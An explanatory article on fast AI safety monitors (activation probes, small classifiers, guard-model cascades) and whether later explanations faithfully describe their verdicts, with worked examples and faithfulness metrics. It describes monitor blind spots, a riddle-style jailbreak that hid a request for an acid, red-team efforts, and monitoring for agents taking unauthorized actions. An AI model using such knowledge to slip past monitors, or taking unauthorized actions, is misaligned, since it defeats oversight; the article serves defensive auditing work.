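# Do later explanations faithfully describe what a fast AI safety monitor decided?

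## What is a fast monitor, and why does another model explain its decisions?

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding agents commonly place a safety monitor beside the main model. The monitor is a separate classifier that checks the user's request, the model's answer, or both for harmful content. It gives each message a verdict, such as "safe", "unsafe" or "escalate" (send the message on for a closer look), and the service lets the message through or blocks it accordingly.

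The check runs on every message, so it has to be cheap and quick. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison the testing firm made in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, calls a guardrail "a tax on every request", because it adds delay and cost but no feature that a user asked for. An operator can hide much of an input check's delay by running the check alongside the main model. The delay from an output check is harder to hide, since the service may have to hold text back until the monitor clears it.

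These pressures favour the fast monitor, a classifier that uses little compute and scores or labels live traffic in milliseconds, without giving reasons. If someone later wants reasons, the operator can ask a slower language model to explain the decision. The model produces that explanation through a different computation from the one that blocked the message, so it may not match how the monitor reached its decision.

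### Three kinds of fast monitor

A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the AI model it monitors. Activations are the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. The model computes them anyway, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the research behind the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on user-facing versions of its Gemini model. The simplest kind they consider, a linear probe, computes

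$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the activation vector of token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens, $w$ is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result to a number between 0 and 1. If $p$ is above a threshold, the service treats the message as misuse.

Whoever sets that threshold must trade missed attacks against false alarms. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Their selected probe, more elaborate than the linear one, had a weighted error of 2.64% on cyberattack prompts, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted for the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues likewise found, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that linear probes require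 almost no extra computation and perform as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

Probes can also score a conversation token by token while the model is still writing. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a very small probe, with about 350,000 trainable parameters, built for Reflection AI's model Beam. With 64 concurrent users and the probe on its own graphics processor, output throughput fell by 0.6%. When the probe shared a processor with the model, throughput fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

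This probe learned from labels produced by a slow offline workflow, in which a language model worked through a fixed graph of policy questions about each passage and ended with "harmful" or "harmless". Its training included only that final label, not the reasons behind it. An explainer that works through the same policy questions may therefore explain well how such labels are produced and still miss whatever pattern in the activations the probe learned to use.

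The small text classifier reads the text of a message. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 0.3 billion parameters. The classifier takes the names of the possible labels followed by the message as input, and scores every label in a single pass. Besides safe and unsafe, the labels cover 14 categories of harm and 11 styles of jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its rules). By default, a message counts as unsafe if the safety score marks it as unsafe or if the classifier detects any harm category.

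A category such as "violence" is one more output of the same pass, though it looks like a reason and Zaratiana and colleagues intend the harm categories partly for audit logs. GLiGuard flagged the question "What is your least favorite part about family gatherings?" as hate and discrimination, and that label doesn't show what in the sentence triggered it.

A label-only guard model is a full language model, usually with several billion parameters, trained to check a conversation against a list of forbidden categories and write out a verdict. Its architecture would let it write a paragraph of reasons, but its training makes it stop after the label. Meta's Llama Guard 3-8B, for example, writes about three tokens per item. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) places small text classifiers in a middle tier, between narrow filters for a single problem and these larger models, which are expensive to run on all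 traffic because they write token by token.

As a rough guide to the speed differences, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that guard classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds per item on one graphics card. A probe took 26 milliseconds when it had to run its own model to get activations, and 4 milliseconds when it reused the computation of a model that was already running. Some operators combine these kinds of monitor in a cascade, where a stage that uses little compute passes selected items to one that uses more.

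### What written reasons cost

The clearest measurements of how much time giving reasons adds come from *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which timed a range of guard models under one procedure, in batches of eight inputs. The table gives the average time per input for the 8-billion-parameter versions.

| Guard model | What it writes | Time to verdict | Extra time for explanation | Tokens written |
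|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | label only | 29 ms | none offered | 3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | label only | 64 ms | none offered | 12 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | label, then reasons on request | 34 ms | 1,159 ms | 1, then 235 |
| ThinkGuard-8B | label, then reasons on request | 38 ms | 1,453 ms | 7, then 433 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | reasons, then label | 792 ms | included | 285 |
| REALGUARD-8B | label; a separate small model writes reasons on request | 57 ms | 245 ms | 15, then 122 |

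A monitor takes longer when it generates more text. GuardReasoner-8B writes its reasons before its label, so its verdict arrives only after about 285 tokens, which take 792 milliseconds. ThinkGuard-8B gives its label first, after about 38 milliseconds, then spends another 1,453 milliseconds on its explanation, roughly 39 times as long as the verdict took. An operator who skips the explanation on live traffic and generates it only for occasional audits saves nearly all of that time.

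These times are comparable only with others in the table. Zaratiana and colleagues also timed the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, using different software and one message at a time, and measured more than 420 milliseconds, compared with the 64 that Liu and colleagues measured.

Waiting for reasons might still be worthwhile if they made the verdicts much better. Liu and colleagues tested this by training two versions of GuardReasoner, a model that had already learned from written rationales. One version output only labels, and the other kept writing a rationale first. They scored both on F1, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that were correct. At 8 billion parameters, the label-only version scored 82.95 and the version with rationales 83.61. At 3 billion, the scores were 82.98 and 82.78. This suggests that writing a rationale for every live message adds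 very little accuracy, so an operator with millions of messages to screen has little reason to wait for one. Rationales may still be useful in training, since both versions started from a model that had learned from them.

### Who asks for reasons later

The demand for reasons comes after the fact, from people with different jobs to do.

An incident reviewer starts from a failure, such as a harmful answer that got through. The reviewer has to work out what score the monitor gave, how close it was to the threshold, and which part of the exchange affected the score. The reviewer wants to know whether the same miss will happen again.

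A user who appeals a block wants to know whether the service applied its own rules properly and, if it did, what to change in the message. The user also relies on the explanation to argue the appeal. If the explanation gives the wrong reason, the user will argue against something that had nothing to do with the block.

Engineers who fix false alarms probably have the strictest need for faithful explanations, because they will change the monitor based on what they learn. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. To loosen a safeguard that far without letting dangerous requests through, a team has to know what causes the false alarms.

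Regulators care less about any single message. They would want to know whether, across many decisions, the monitor relies on the operator's declared grounds or on something correlated with them, such as a dialect or a profession. One well-written explanation is poor evidence of which it relies on, and many are no better if the explainer drew them all from the written policy.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

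Suppose a chemistry student asks a chatbot how to work out the lethal dose of caffeine for rats from a table in a lab handout. A small text classifier scores the message as unsafe, and the service blocks it. The student appeals, so the operator gives the message and the verdict to a language model and asks for an explanation. The model writes that the user showed intent to cause harm. But the classifier had reacted to the words "lethal dose", and the same question would have gone through if it had said "median dose" instead.

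The decision basis of a verdict is the input features and internal computation that caused it. For the student's question, that means the two words, the weights that turned them into a high score, and the threshold the score crossed. The explainer is the model, or part of a model, that later writes an account of the verdict. An explanation is faithful if it correctly states the decision basis. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

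"Intent to cause harm" is a plausible explanation because safety policies commonly cover intent, and a poisoner could ask about lethal doses. It is also unfaithful, because no estimate of the student's intent contributed to the block. Researchers call this a post-hoc rationalization, a justification written after a verdict using reasons that played no part in producing it. The faithful explanation is that two words pushed a score over a threshold. Most readers would find that weak, so a reviewer who picks the more satisfying explanation will pick the wrong one.

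An explanation written after a decision is not necessarily a rationalization. If the operator had rerun the classifier without the two words, seen the verdict change, and given that result to the explainer, the explainer could have written a faithful account days after the block. But the explainer usually lacks evidence about the classifier. It has the message, the verdict, and perhaps the policy, which let it work out why a sensible judge would have blocked the question.

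Real classifiers make errors that look much like the student's case. When Zaratiana and colleagues read through GLiGuard's false alarms, they found harmless sentences containing "charge", "punish" and "burn it down", and concluded that the model reacts to surface wording without considering enough context. They are very likely right about many of these cases, but they based this conclusion on reading the errors and did not report rerunning the classifier without those words. Their account is a plausible explanation by outside readers, and we won't know whether it is faithful until somebody runs that test.

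### Three separate questions

Discussions of monitoring easily confuse three questions about a verdict and its explanation: whether the verdict was right, whether the explainer agrees with it, and whether the explanation states why the monitor reached it. Answering the first requires comparing the verdict with the policy or with careful human judgment. The second requires comparing the explainer's own judgment with the verdict, and the third requires comparing the explanation with the decision basis.

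In the student's case, the verdict was wrong, the explainer agreed with it, and the explanation was unfaithful. If a would-be poisoner sent a message with the same two words, the classifier would block it because of those words, and the explainer would again cite intent to cause harm. The verdict would be right, the explainer would agree with it, and the description of the sender would be true, but the explanation would be just as unfaithful because the classifier reacted to the words, not the intent. An operator could therefore collect many correct verdicts with sensible explanations and learn nothing about what the monitor responds to.

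Disagreement between the explainer and the monitor is no better a guide. A careful explainer might write that the student's question is ordinary coursework and the service should have allowed it. That would help the student win the appeal, but it wouldn't tell the engineer what to fix.

Liu and colleagues give a different example, in which a fluent explanation supported a wrong verdict. A user asked whether "digoxen" is fatal, and an assistant replied that it is not, although an overdose of digoxin, a heart drug, can kill. Their guard model labelled the reply unharmful, and the model that writes explanations added that the reply "provides factual information without any negative implications". The example does not show whether the guard model passed the reply because it looked factual. To test their explanations at scale, Liu and colleagues had a language model judge whether each one supported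 the correct label and whether it would be useful to a reviewer. They acknowledge that this kind of usefulness does not establish causal faithfulness.

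## In a cascade, whose decision is being explained?

A single classifier judged the student's caffeine question, so there was only one decision to explain. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, both run several monitors in sequence. In such a cascade, the outcome for the user depends on both the first stage, which uses little compute, and the later stage, which uses more. A full explanation of a block has to cover why the first stage flagged the exchange and why the later stage confirmed the flag. An explanation can easily cover only the confirmation, because the later stage is more likely to leave readable reasons.

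Kramár and colleagues recount that Viola and Jones used a cascade in 2001 to detect objects in images. A fast layer rejected most negative examples and left the ambiguous ones to slower layers. The same design saves computation in safety monitoring, since nearly all traffic is harmless and a fast monitor can clear most of it.

### One message, step by step

Suppose the student's service adds a second stage to its small text classifier. Stage two is a reasoning model, which reads the message alongside the safety policy and writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. The message now takes this route:

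1. The small classifier reads the message and gives it a harm score of 0.62.
2. The service compares that score with an escalation threshold, which the operator has set at 0.30.
3. Because 0.62 is higher, the service sends the message to the reasoning model. A message that scored 0.29 would have gone straight through.
4. The reasoning model reads the message, writes a few sentences about it, and ends with "safe" or "unsafe".
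5. The service acts on that verdict by letting the message through or blocking it.
6. The service writes a log entry, which might hold no more than the time, the message and the word "blocked".

Crossing the threshold in step 2 only makes the user wait briefly, so the operator can set it lower than the threshold of a classifier that works alone and accept many false alarms. A stage-one flag therefore means only that the fast monitor could not rule out harm. An explainer that presents such a flag as a finding of harm overstates it, even if the message was harmful.

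Step 4 does not require the reasoning model to be given the classifier's score of 0.62, or the fact that the words "lethal dose" produced it. The model evaluates the message afresh, so its written reasons can at best faithfully explain its own verdict. They contain no information about the classifier's verdict.

### A million exchanges

Some invented numbers illustrate how much of the traffic each stage decides. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful. Stage one catches 95% of the harmful exchanges (950) and wrongly flags 5% of the 999,000 harmless ones (49,950). It sends these 50,900 exchanges to stage two and decides the other 949,100 itself. Stage two catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, so it blocks about 1,402.

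| Route | Exchanges | Harmful among them | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one lets it through | 949,100 | 50 | stage one alone |
| Stage one escalates, stage two lets it through | 49,498 | 48 | stage two, overruling stage one |
| Stage one escalates, stage two blocks | 1,402 | 902 | both stages |

The 1,402 blocks are the cases most likely to end in an appeal, and about 500 of them are mistakes. For each one, stage two's reasoning can show the user why the reasoning model confirmed the alarm but not why stage one raised it, although the block would not have happened without that alarm.

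That gap matters most when stage one treats some group of users differently. Suppose stage one flags half of all harmless questions from toxicologists, instead of the usual 5%, and stage two wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless exchanges it receives, whoever sent them. The system then blocks 0.5% of toxicologists' harmless questions and 0.05% of everyone else's. The tenfold difference comes entirely from stage one. An auditor who read every one of stage two's explanations would see that it treats toxicologists like everyone else, and would have no reason to suspect the stage-one classifier.

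The largest group is the 949,100 exchanges that stage one alone let through. If one of the 50 harmful ones leads to an incident, somebody will ask why the service allowed it. It was allowed because its score fell below 0.30, and the basis for that decision is whatever in the text or the activations kept the score there. Any other reason an explainer might give, such as that the request appeared educational, is a later reconstruction, because no part of the system made that judgment.

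Running stage two on the missed exchange afterwards is useful, but it doesn't show why stage one passed the exchange. If the reasoning model classifies the exchange as unsafe, the operator learns that stage one made an error, but not what caused it. If the model classifies it as safe, the operator gets a fluent argument for a pass that happened for some other reason. This second result is probably more dangerous, because the argument looks like an explanation of stage one's decision.

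An operator could reduce the problem by sending a random sample of unflagged exchanges to stage two as they arrive. With these numbers, a 5% sample would add 47,455 exchanges, nearly doubling stage two's work, and would probably contain only two or three of the 50 harmful ones. Over a long enough period, the sample would give a fair estimate of how often stage one misses. It would also add a new reason for escalation, so an accurate explanation of why the system looked at a sampled exchange would have to say that it was picked at random.

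### Anthropic's cascade blends the two scores

In the invented cascade, stage two makes the final decision, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed design in which it does not. Anthropic built the system to guard its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks, and the researchers tested it with people paid to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

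In an earlier version, stage one was a small language model and stage two was a classifier about three times its size. Stage one passed around 10% of traffic to stage two. If one pass through the large classifier takes 1 unit of compute, this cascade used an average of about 0.33 units per input for stage one and 0.10 for stage two, so stage one accounted for 77% of the total. The production version replaces the small language model with a linear probe on the guarded model's activations, which takes almost no compute, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to stage two. The average drops from 0.43 units to roughly 0.055, which fits the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

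The production version ran on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, as a shadow deployment, meaning a trial alongside the live service. Of every million exchanges, the probe alone cleared about 945,000 and escalated about 55,000 to stage two. About 500 of those, fewer than one in a hundred, ended in a refusal. Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the cascade and found one serious weakness, but no single jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

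Stage two here is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned as a classifier, and the cascade uses its score. It supplies no paragraph of reasons for a reviewer to consult. When an exchange reaches it, the system combines both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a logit, the raw score that a monitor converts to a probability of harm between 0 and 1. It is positive when that probability is above one half and negative when it is below. The probe's weight is slightly larger than the classifier's, so the probe has more than half of the total weight even on exchanges it has handed over to the classifier.

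Suppose an exchange has a probe logit of 4 and a classifier logit of −3. The classifier alone would put the probability of harm at about 5%. But the weighted logits sum to 2.2 − 1.35 = 0.85, a probability of about 70%, so the service blocks the exchange if the operator's threshold is one half. An explainer that treated the larger, second-stage classifier as the decision maker would try to explain why that classifier found the exchange harmful, when it had in fact rated it harmless. A faithful explanation would attribute the block to the probe's score, which outweighed the classifier's.

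How often this happens on live traffic is unknown. But the arithmetic shows that "stage two confirmed it" may be a false description of a block, and that checking this requires both logits.

Timing adds another complication. This probe smooths its running score over recent tokens so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. In live use, it does this with an exponential moving average, which in its usual form is

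$$s_t = \beta\, s_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the probe's logit at token $t$, $s_t$ is the smoothed score, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly earlier tokens fade. The service escalates as soon as the smoothed score crosses the threshold. This might happen at the 200th token of an answer, when the rest of the answer does not yet exist. An explainer that reads the whole conversation a week later also sees the user's angry follow-up and the three rephrased attempts. It may well cite them as signs of bad intent, although none of them could have affected the verdict.

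### OpenAI's two tiers answer different questions

Anthropic's two stages both estimate whether an exchange is harmful. The two-tier monitor described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) divides the work differently. OpenAI introduced the monitor in July 2025 with the launch of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code, to prevent the agent from helping with biological weapons. The monitor scans user messages, calls to external tools and the final output.

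Tier one is a fast classifier that checks only whether the content is about biology. If it is, the content goes to tier two, a reasoning model that places the response in a taxonomy of biological threats. The taxonomy distinguishes among weaponization, which has hardly any legitimate use; high-risk dual-use work, such as modifying a virus that can spread; and low-risk material, such as general scientific explanations. The category determines whether the user may see the response.

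This division makes the escalation easier to explain. A biology student whose harmless question went to tier two can be told truthfully that the classifier labeled it as biology, which is unalarming and doesn't require anyone to invent a suspicion. That answer is shallow, because it doesn't identify which words made the text look like biology. The label is also sometimes wrong. OpenAI reports that tier one has a recall of 0.960, the share of biology content it catches, and a precision of 0.737, the share of its flags that concern biology. About a quarter of what it escalates is therefore about something else.

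The split makes passes harder to explain. If a dangerous request gets past tier one, it is because the classifier scored it as off-topic, and the system never estimated its danger. The explanation "the monitor judged this request to be low risk" would be wrong, because only tier two is built to judge risk.

For tier two, OpenAI reports a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 on a deliberately hard test set, which included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. The product of the two tiers' recalls, about 80%, is not a valid estimate of how much dangerous content the cascade catches, because the tier-one recall was measured on a sample resembling ordinary traffic with machine-made labels, and the tier-two recall was measured on difficult cases that biology experts labelled by hand.

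Tier two's reasoning model writes a chain of thought, working text that comes before its answer. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute access to its reasoning monitors' chains of thought, which made it easier for the institute to find weaknesses to attack. The chain of thought covers only tier two, but it has a large advantage over a later explanation of a block because the model wrote it while reaching its verdict.

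### Longer chains and other ways of choosing

A cascade can have more than two stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers the company uses on its internal traffic to catch AI agents taking unauthorized actions. Activation probes form layer 0, and the layers above it are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. In August 2026, SecurityWeek described OpenAI's multistage monitoring as running activation classifiers on every token a model generates and sending anomalies to automated review.

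As many as four automated layers may have handled a case before a person deals with it. The most detailed account will probably come from an automated investigator that joined late and had time to examine the case. That account may be what the responder needs to stop an incident. But it is a poor guide to why the probes caught one agent and missed a similar one, because a thorough investigation can uncover much that the probes never responded to.

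All of these cascades escalate the exchanges that their first stage scores as most suspicious or most relevant. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested a different rule in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on the activations of the open model Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations that could lead to significant real-world harm, such as those where a chatbot gives medical or investment advice. With false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Neither is good enough to act on alone, which is the usual argument for combining them.

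Their cascade sends the conversations that the probe is least sure about to a language model. It ranks all conversations by probe score and selects those closest to the middle of the ranking. With a budget of 10%, for example, it selects the 45th to the 55th percentile. For the selected conversations, the system averages the language model's score with the probe's. All other conversations keep the probe score alone.

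This reverses the pattern in the invented example. The conversations that the probe rates as most alarming never reach the language model. An operator who blocked conversations based on those scores would have only the probe's decision to explain.

The ranking also makes whether a conversation goes to the language model depend on the scores of all the other conversations in the pool. The same conversation with the same score could go to the language model on a quiet day and stay with the probe on a day full of attacks, so its content alone can't explain why it got a closer look. McKenzie and colleagues tested the method on data that was half high-stakes and half low-stakes, where the middle of the ranking is a sensible place to look for doubtful cases. On live traffic, where harmful exchanges might be one in a thousand, the middle of the ranking would be ordinary chat, so an operator would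 have to centre the band somewhere else.

### Agreeing on the label for different reasons

Both stages can label an exchange "unsafe" for different reasons, so the reasons from stage two may not explain the decision of the whole system. Suppose, in a variation on the caffeine question, somebody asks for the lethal dose of caffeine for an adult and whether the person would taste it in coffee. The small classifier flags the message because of "lethal dose". The reasoning model blocks it because the question about taste suggests a plan to poison someone without their knowledge.

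The stages agree, and both are right. If the user leaves out the question about taste, the classifier still flags the message, but the reasoning model classifies it as a common safety question and allows it. If the user instead keeps the question about taste and writes "how much caffeine is too much", the classifier gives a low score and the message never reaches the reasoning model. The block needed both the phrase "lethal dose" and the question about taste. An explanation that mentions only the covert poisoning faithfully describes stage two, but it would lead an engineer to believe that the system catches covert poisoning, when it does so only if the user says "lethal dose".

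There is some evidence that real stages differ in this way. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their monitors ranked a set of jailbreak attempts from most to least harmful. The probe's ranking agreed less with that of the small external classifier than two external classifiers agreed with each other, even though the probe had learned from scores that another text classifier gave to examples from the same source. The researchers conclude that the probe appears to use signals that complement those of the external classifiers, and the combination of probe and classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which could cause toxicologists' requests to be escalated disproportionately often.

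McKenzie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They paired their probe with language-model monitors of several sizes, including a fine-tuned model with only 1 billion parameters. Alone, this model did worse than the probe, but the two together did better than the probe alone. A weaker monitor can only help if it is right in some cases where the probe is wrong, so the two must make different errors.

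Both results come from comparing scores, so they give only limited evidence about the monitors' reasons. Two monitors that err on different exchanges must be using different information at least some of the time. When they agree on an exchange, they might be responding to the same words or to entirely different ones, and a correlation across thousands of exchanges can't show which. Still, the results make shared reasons a poor default assumption. An explainer relies on that assumption whenever it reads stage two's output and writes "the system flagged this because".

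### What the log has to hold

An operator who wants to test stage one by removing words, as the student's operator could have done, must first reproduce the original decision. That depends on what the operator kept. The requirements below are an inference from how these cascades compute their verdicts, not a published standard:

- the exact text that each stage read, with the earlier turns of the conversation and the token at which the alarm went off
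- the score from every stage, and the combined score if the system blends them
- the thresholds and blending weights in force at the time, or the cut-off scores if the system selects by rank
- the version of every monitor, of the model whose activations a probe reads, and of any policy text that a reasoning monitor received
- the activations themselves, or the means to recompute them
- the reason for escalation (a high score or a random draw), the final action, and any reasoning that a monitor wrote at the time

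The text has to include both the prompt and the reply. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attack that hides a request for hydrochloric acid in a riddle that calls the acid "winter's breath", and the model replies in the same terms. The reply alone reads like a fairy tale. For this reason, Anthropic's classifiers judge replies together with their prompts. A reviewer who had only the blocked reply would conclude that the monitor had malfunctioned.

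Activations are difficult to keep because they take up so much space. Cunningham and colleagues got their best results from a probe that reads every layer of the guarded model, and their worked example is a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, or 188,416 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, an exchange of 2,000 tokens would fill about 750 megabytes, and a million such exchanges would fill about 750 terabytes. Few operators would store that much for an occasional appeal. Keeping activations only for the 1,402 blocks in the invented example would take about one terabyte, which is manageable, but it would leave out every exchange that the service let through.

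The probe's score at each token takes far less storage. Each score is a single number, so a 2,000-token exchange takes about 8 kilobytes, and a million such exchanges take about 8 gigabytes. The live system needs only the latest value of its moving average, so the score history is lost unless the operator saves it. That history would show a reviewer where in the exchange the score began to climb. This is a useful clue but not conclusive, because the activations at each token also carry information from earlier tokens. A score that jumps at the word "dose" may have done so because of something three paragraphs earlier.

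The practical way to recover everything beyond the scores is to recompute it. The operator feeds the saved text through the same version of the guarded model and applies the same probe to the activations. This requires keeping a large model's weights after the service has moved to its successor, since a probe trained on one model's activations is useless on another's. Running the model on different hardware is also likely to produce small numerical differences, which could push a borderline score across the threshold. The operator therefore needs to check the recomputed score against the logged one. If the two aren't close, the operator is examining a different computation from the one that made the decision.

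Small text classifiers are much easier to replay, because they need only the text, the list of labels and their own weights. Another difficulty with reasoning monitors is that they usually generate text with some randomness, so a second run on the same message may produce different reasons or even a different verdict. Only the original output records what the monitor wrote before deciding.

An operator might log only the exchanges that stage one escalates, to save storage and protect users' privacy. With the numbers above, the operator could then replay all 500 wrongful blocks and the 48 harmful exchanges that stage two released, but not the 50 harmful exchanges that stage one missed, which are slightly more than half of all the misses.

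## How can the match between explanation and decision be measured?

An operator who can replay a monitor's decision can test an explanation of it by changing the message, running the monitor again, and checking whether the verdict changes as the explanation implies. Reading the explanation is not enough, because many different reasons can lead to the same verdict.

### One verdict fits many decision bases

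*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes two copies of a language model, one edited to store Berlin as the capital of France and the other to store London. Both copies should answer "No" when a user asks whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful if it comes from the Berlin copy and unfaithful if it comes from the London copy. A reader who has only the question, the answer and the explanation can't tell which copy produced them.

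A single verdict reveals little about which rule a monitor follows. Suppose the monitor responds only to whether each of three features is present in a message. The features can occur in eight combinations, and a rule can label each combination safe or unsafe, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. One "unsafe" verdict eliminates the 128 rules that would have labeled that combination safe. Each rerun on a new combination halves the number of remaining rules, until the eighth verdict leaves only one. Twenty features would have more than a million combinations, so a tester has to choose the few reruns that test what the explanation states.

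Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also advise against scoring explanations using correct answers supplied by people, because a method has to explain wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

It also isn't enough for the verdict to follow logically from the stated reasons. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) examines models that write an intermediate result before they decide. A decision can match what that result implies even if the model based it directly on the input instead. The researchers therefore also change the intermediate result and check whether the decision changes with it.

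### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness on a toy monitor

An invented monitor with three features is small enough to work through by hand. It computes

$$z = 2.0\,s + 1.5\,c + 0.3\,q - 2.5, \qquad p = \sigma(z)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the message contains the word "synthesis", $c$ is 1 if it names a chemical, and $q$ is 1 if it includes a question about quantity. Each is 0 otherwise. The monitor flags a message when $z$ is above zero, which is the same as $p$ being above one half.

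A student writes, "How much aspirin does this synthesis yield?" All three features are present, so $z$ is 1.3 and $p$ is 0.786, and the monitor flags the message. One explainer's account is that the user asked for a quantity of a drug. Another's is that the message combined the word "synthesis" with the name of a chemical. Many readers would probably prefer the explanation about quantity, because a question about amounts suggests a practical plan.

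Two standard measures for choosing between them come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that point to the evidence behind their outputs. If $x$ is the message, $R$ is the evidence that the explanation cites, and $m(\cdot)$ is the probability that the monitor gives to its original verdict, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(R)$$

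where $x \setminus R$ is the message without the evidence. Comprehensiveness is high when removing the evidence lowers the probability a lot. Sufficiency works the other way round, despite its name: a low value is good, because it means that the evidence alone keeps the probability where it was.

| Evidence cited | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
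|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about quantity | 0.731 | 0.055 | 0.100 | 0.686 |
| "Synthesis" | 0.332 | 0.454 | 0.378 | 0.408 |
| Chemical's name | 0.450 | 0.336 | 0.269 | 0.517 |
| "Synthesis" and the chemical's name | 0.100 | 0.686 | 0.731 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.076 | 0.710 | 0.786 | 0.000 |

The question about quantity has little effect on the verdict. The monitor still flags the message without it, and the question alone scores far below the threshold. Removing the two words lowers the probability by 0.686 and changes the verdict to safe. An explanation that cites the question is therefore unfaithful, even though many readers would prefer it.

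The last row shows that an explanation that cites all of the text gets the best possible score on both measures, even though the student learns nothing from it. Scores are therefore comparable only between explanations that cite about the same amount of text. DeYoung and colleagues handled this by cutting each explanation to the average length of the evidence that people had marked.

Some monitors return a label without a probability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses versions of the two measures that need only the label $f(x)$:

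$$\text{CP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x \setminus R) \neq f(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{SP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(R) = f(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Higher values are better on both of these measures. The two words score 1 on both, and the question about quantity scores 0 on both. The measures are coarse, because removing evidence may not flip the label even when that evidence accounts for most of a very high monitor score. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on a classifier whose explanations came from a separate pass that received the fixed label.

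Explanations are normally written as sentences, which must be converted into a set of words to keep or remove. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues automated this for two datasets in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). They built a new input from the reasons in each explanation and ran the model on it. In one example, a model had to decide whether people talking outside a building were "having a chat before going into the work building". It answered that the text doesn't settle this, explaining that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. But when given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", the same model decided that the second follows from the first, so its stated reason was not sufficient for its original answer. On a commonsense task, up to 40% of explanations failed this test.

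### Does the explanation mention what changed the verdict?

Atanasova and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, by inserting words until the prediction changed and then checking whether the new explanation mentioned them. If $W$ is the set of inserted words, $x'$ is the edited input and $e'$ is the explanation given for it, the rule is

$$\text{if } f(x') \neq f(x) \text{ and } W \cap e' = \emptyset, \text{ then } e' \text{ is unfaithful.}$$

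In their example, a model received a description of a man in a black suit and the statement "A tall person in a suit". It answered that the description neither supports nor contradicts the statement. Adding "blue" before "suit" changed the answer to "contradiction", but the explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which leaves out the word that caused the change.

When a fast monitor has a separate explainer, the tester has to rerun both. The toy monitor passes "How much aspirin does this procedure yield?" with a score of −0.7 and flags it when the tester inserts "synthesis" before "procedure". The explainer then receives the edited message and the new verdict. It fails the test if it writes about the amount of aspirin and never mentions synthesis.

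Atanasova and colleagues tested models built on T5-base, a small language model, on three datasets. In the worst setups, they found such failures for 37% to 59% of test items. They warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness, because the test covers only reasons for changed predictions, and only those that the search found. For the same reason, passing the test does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

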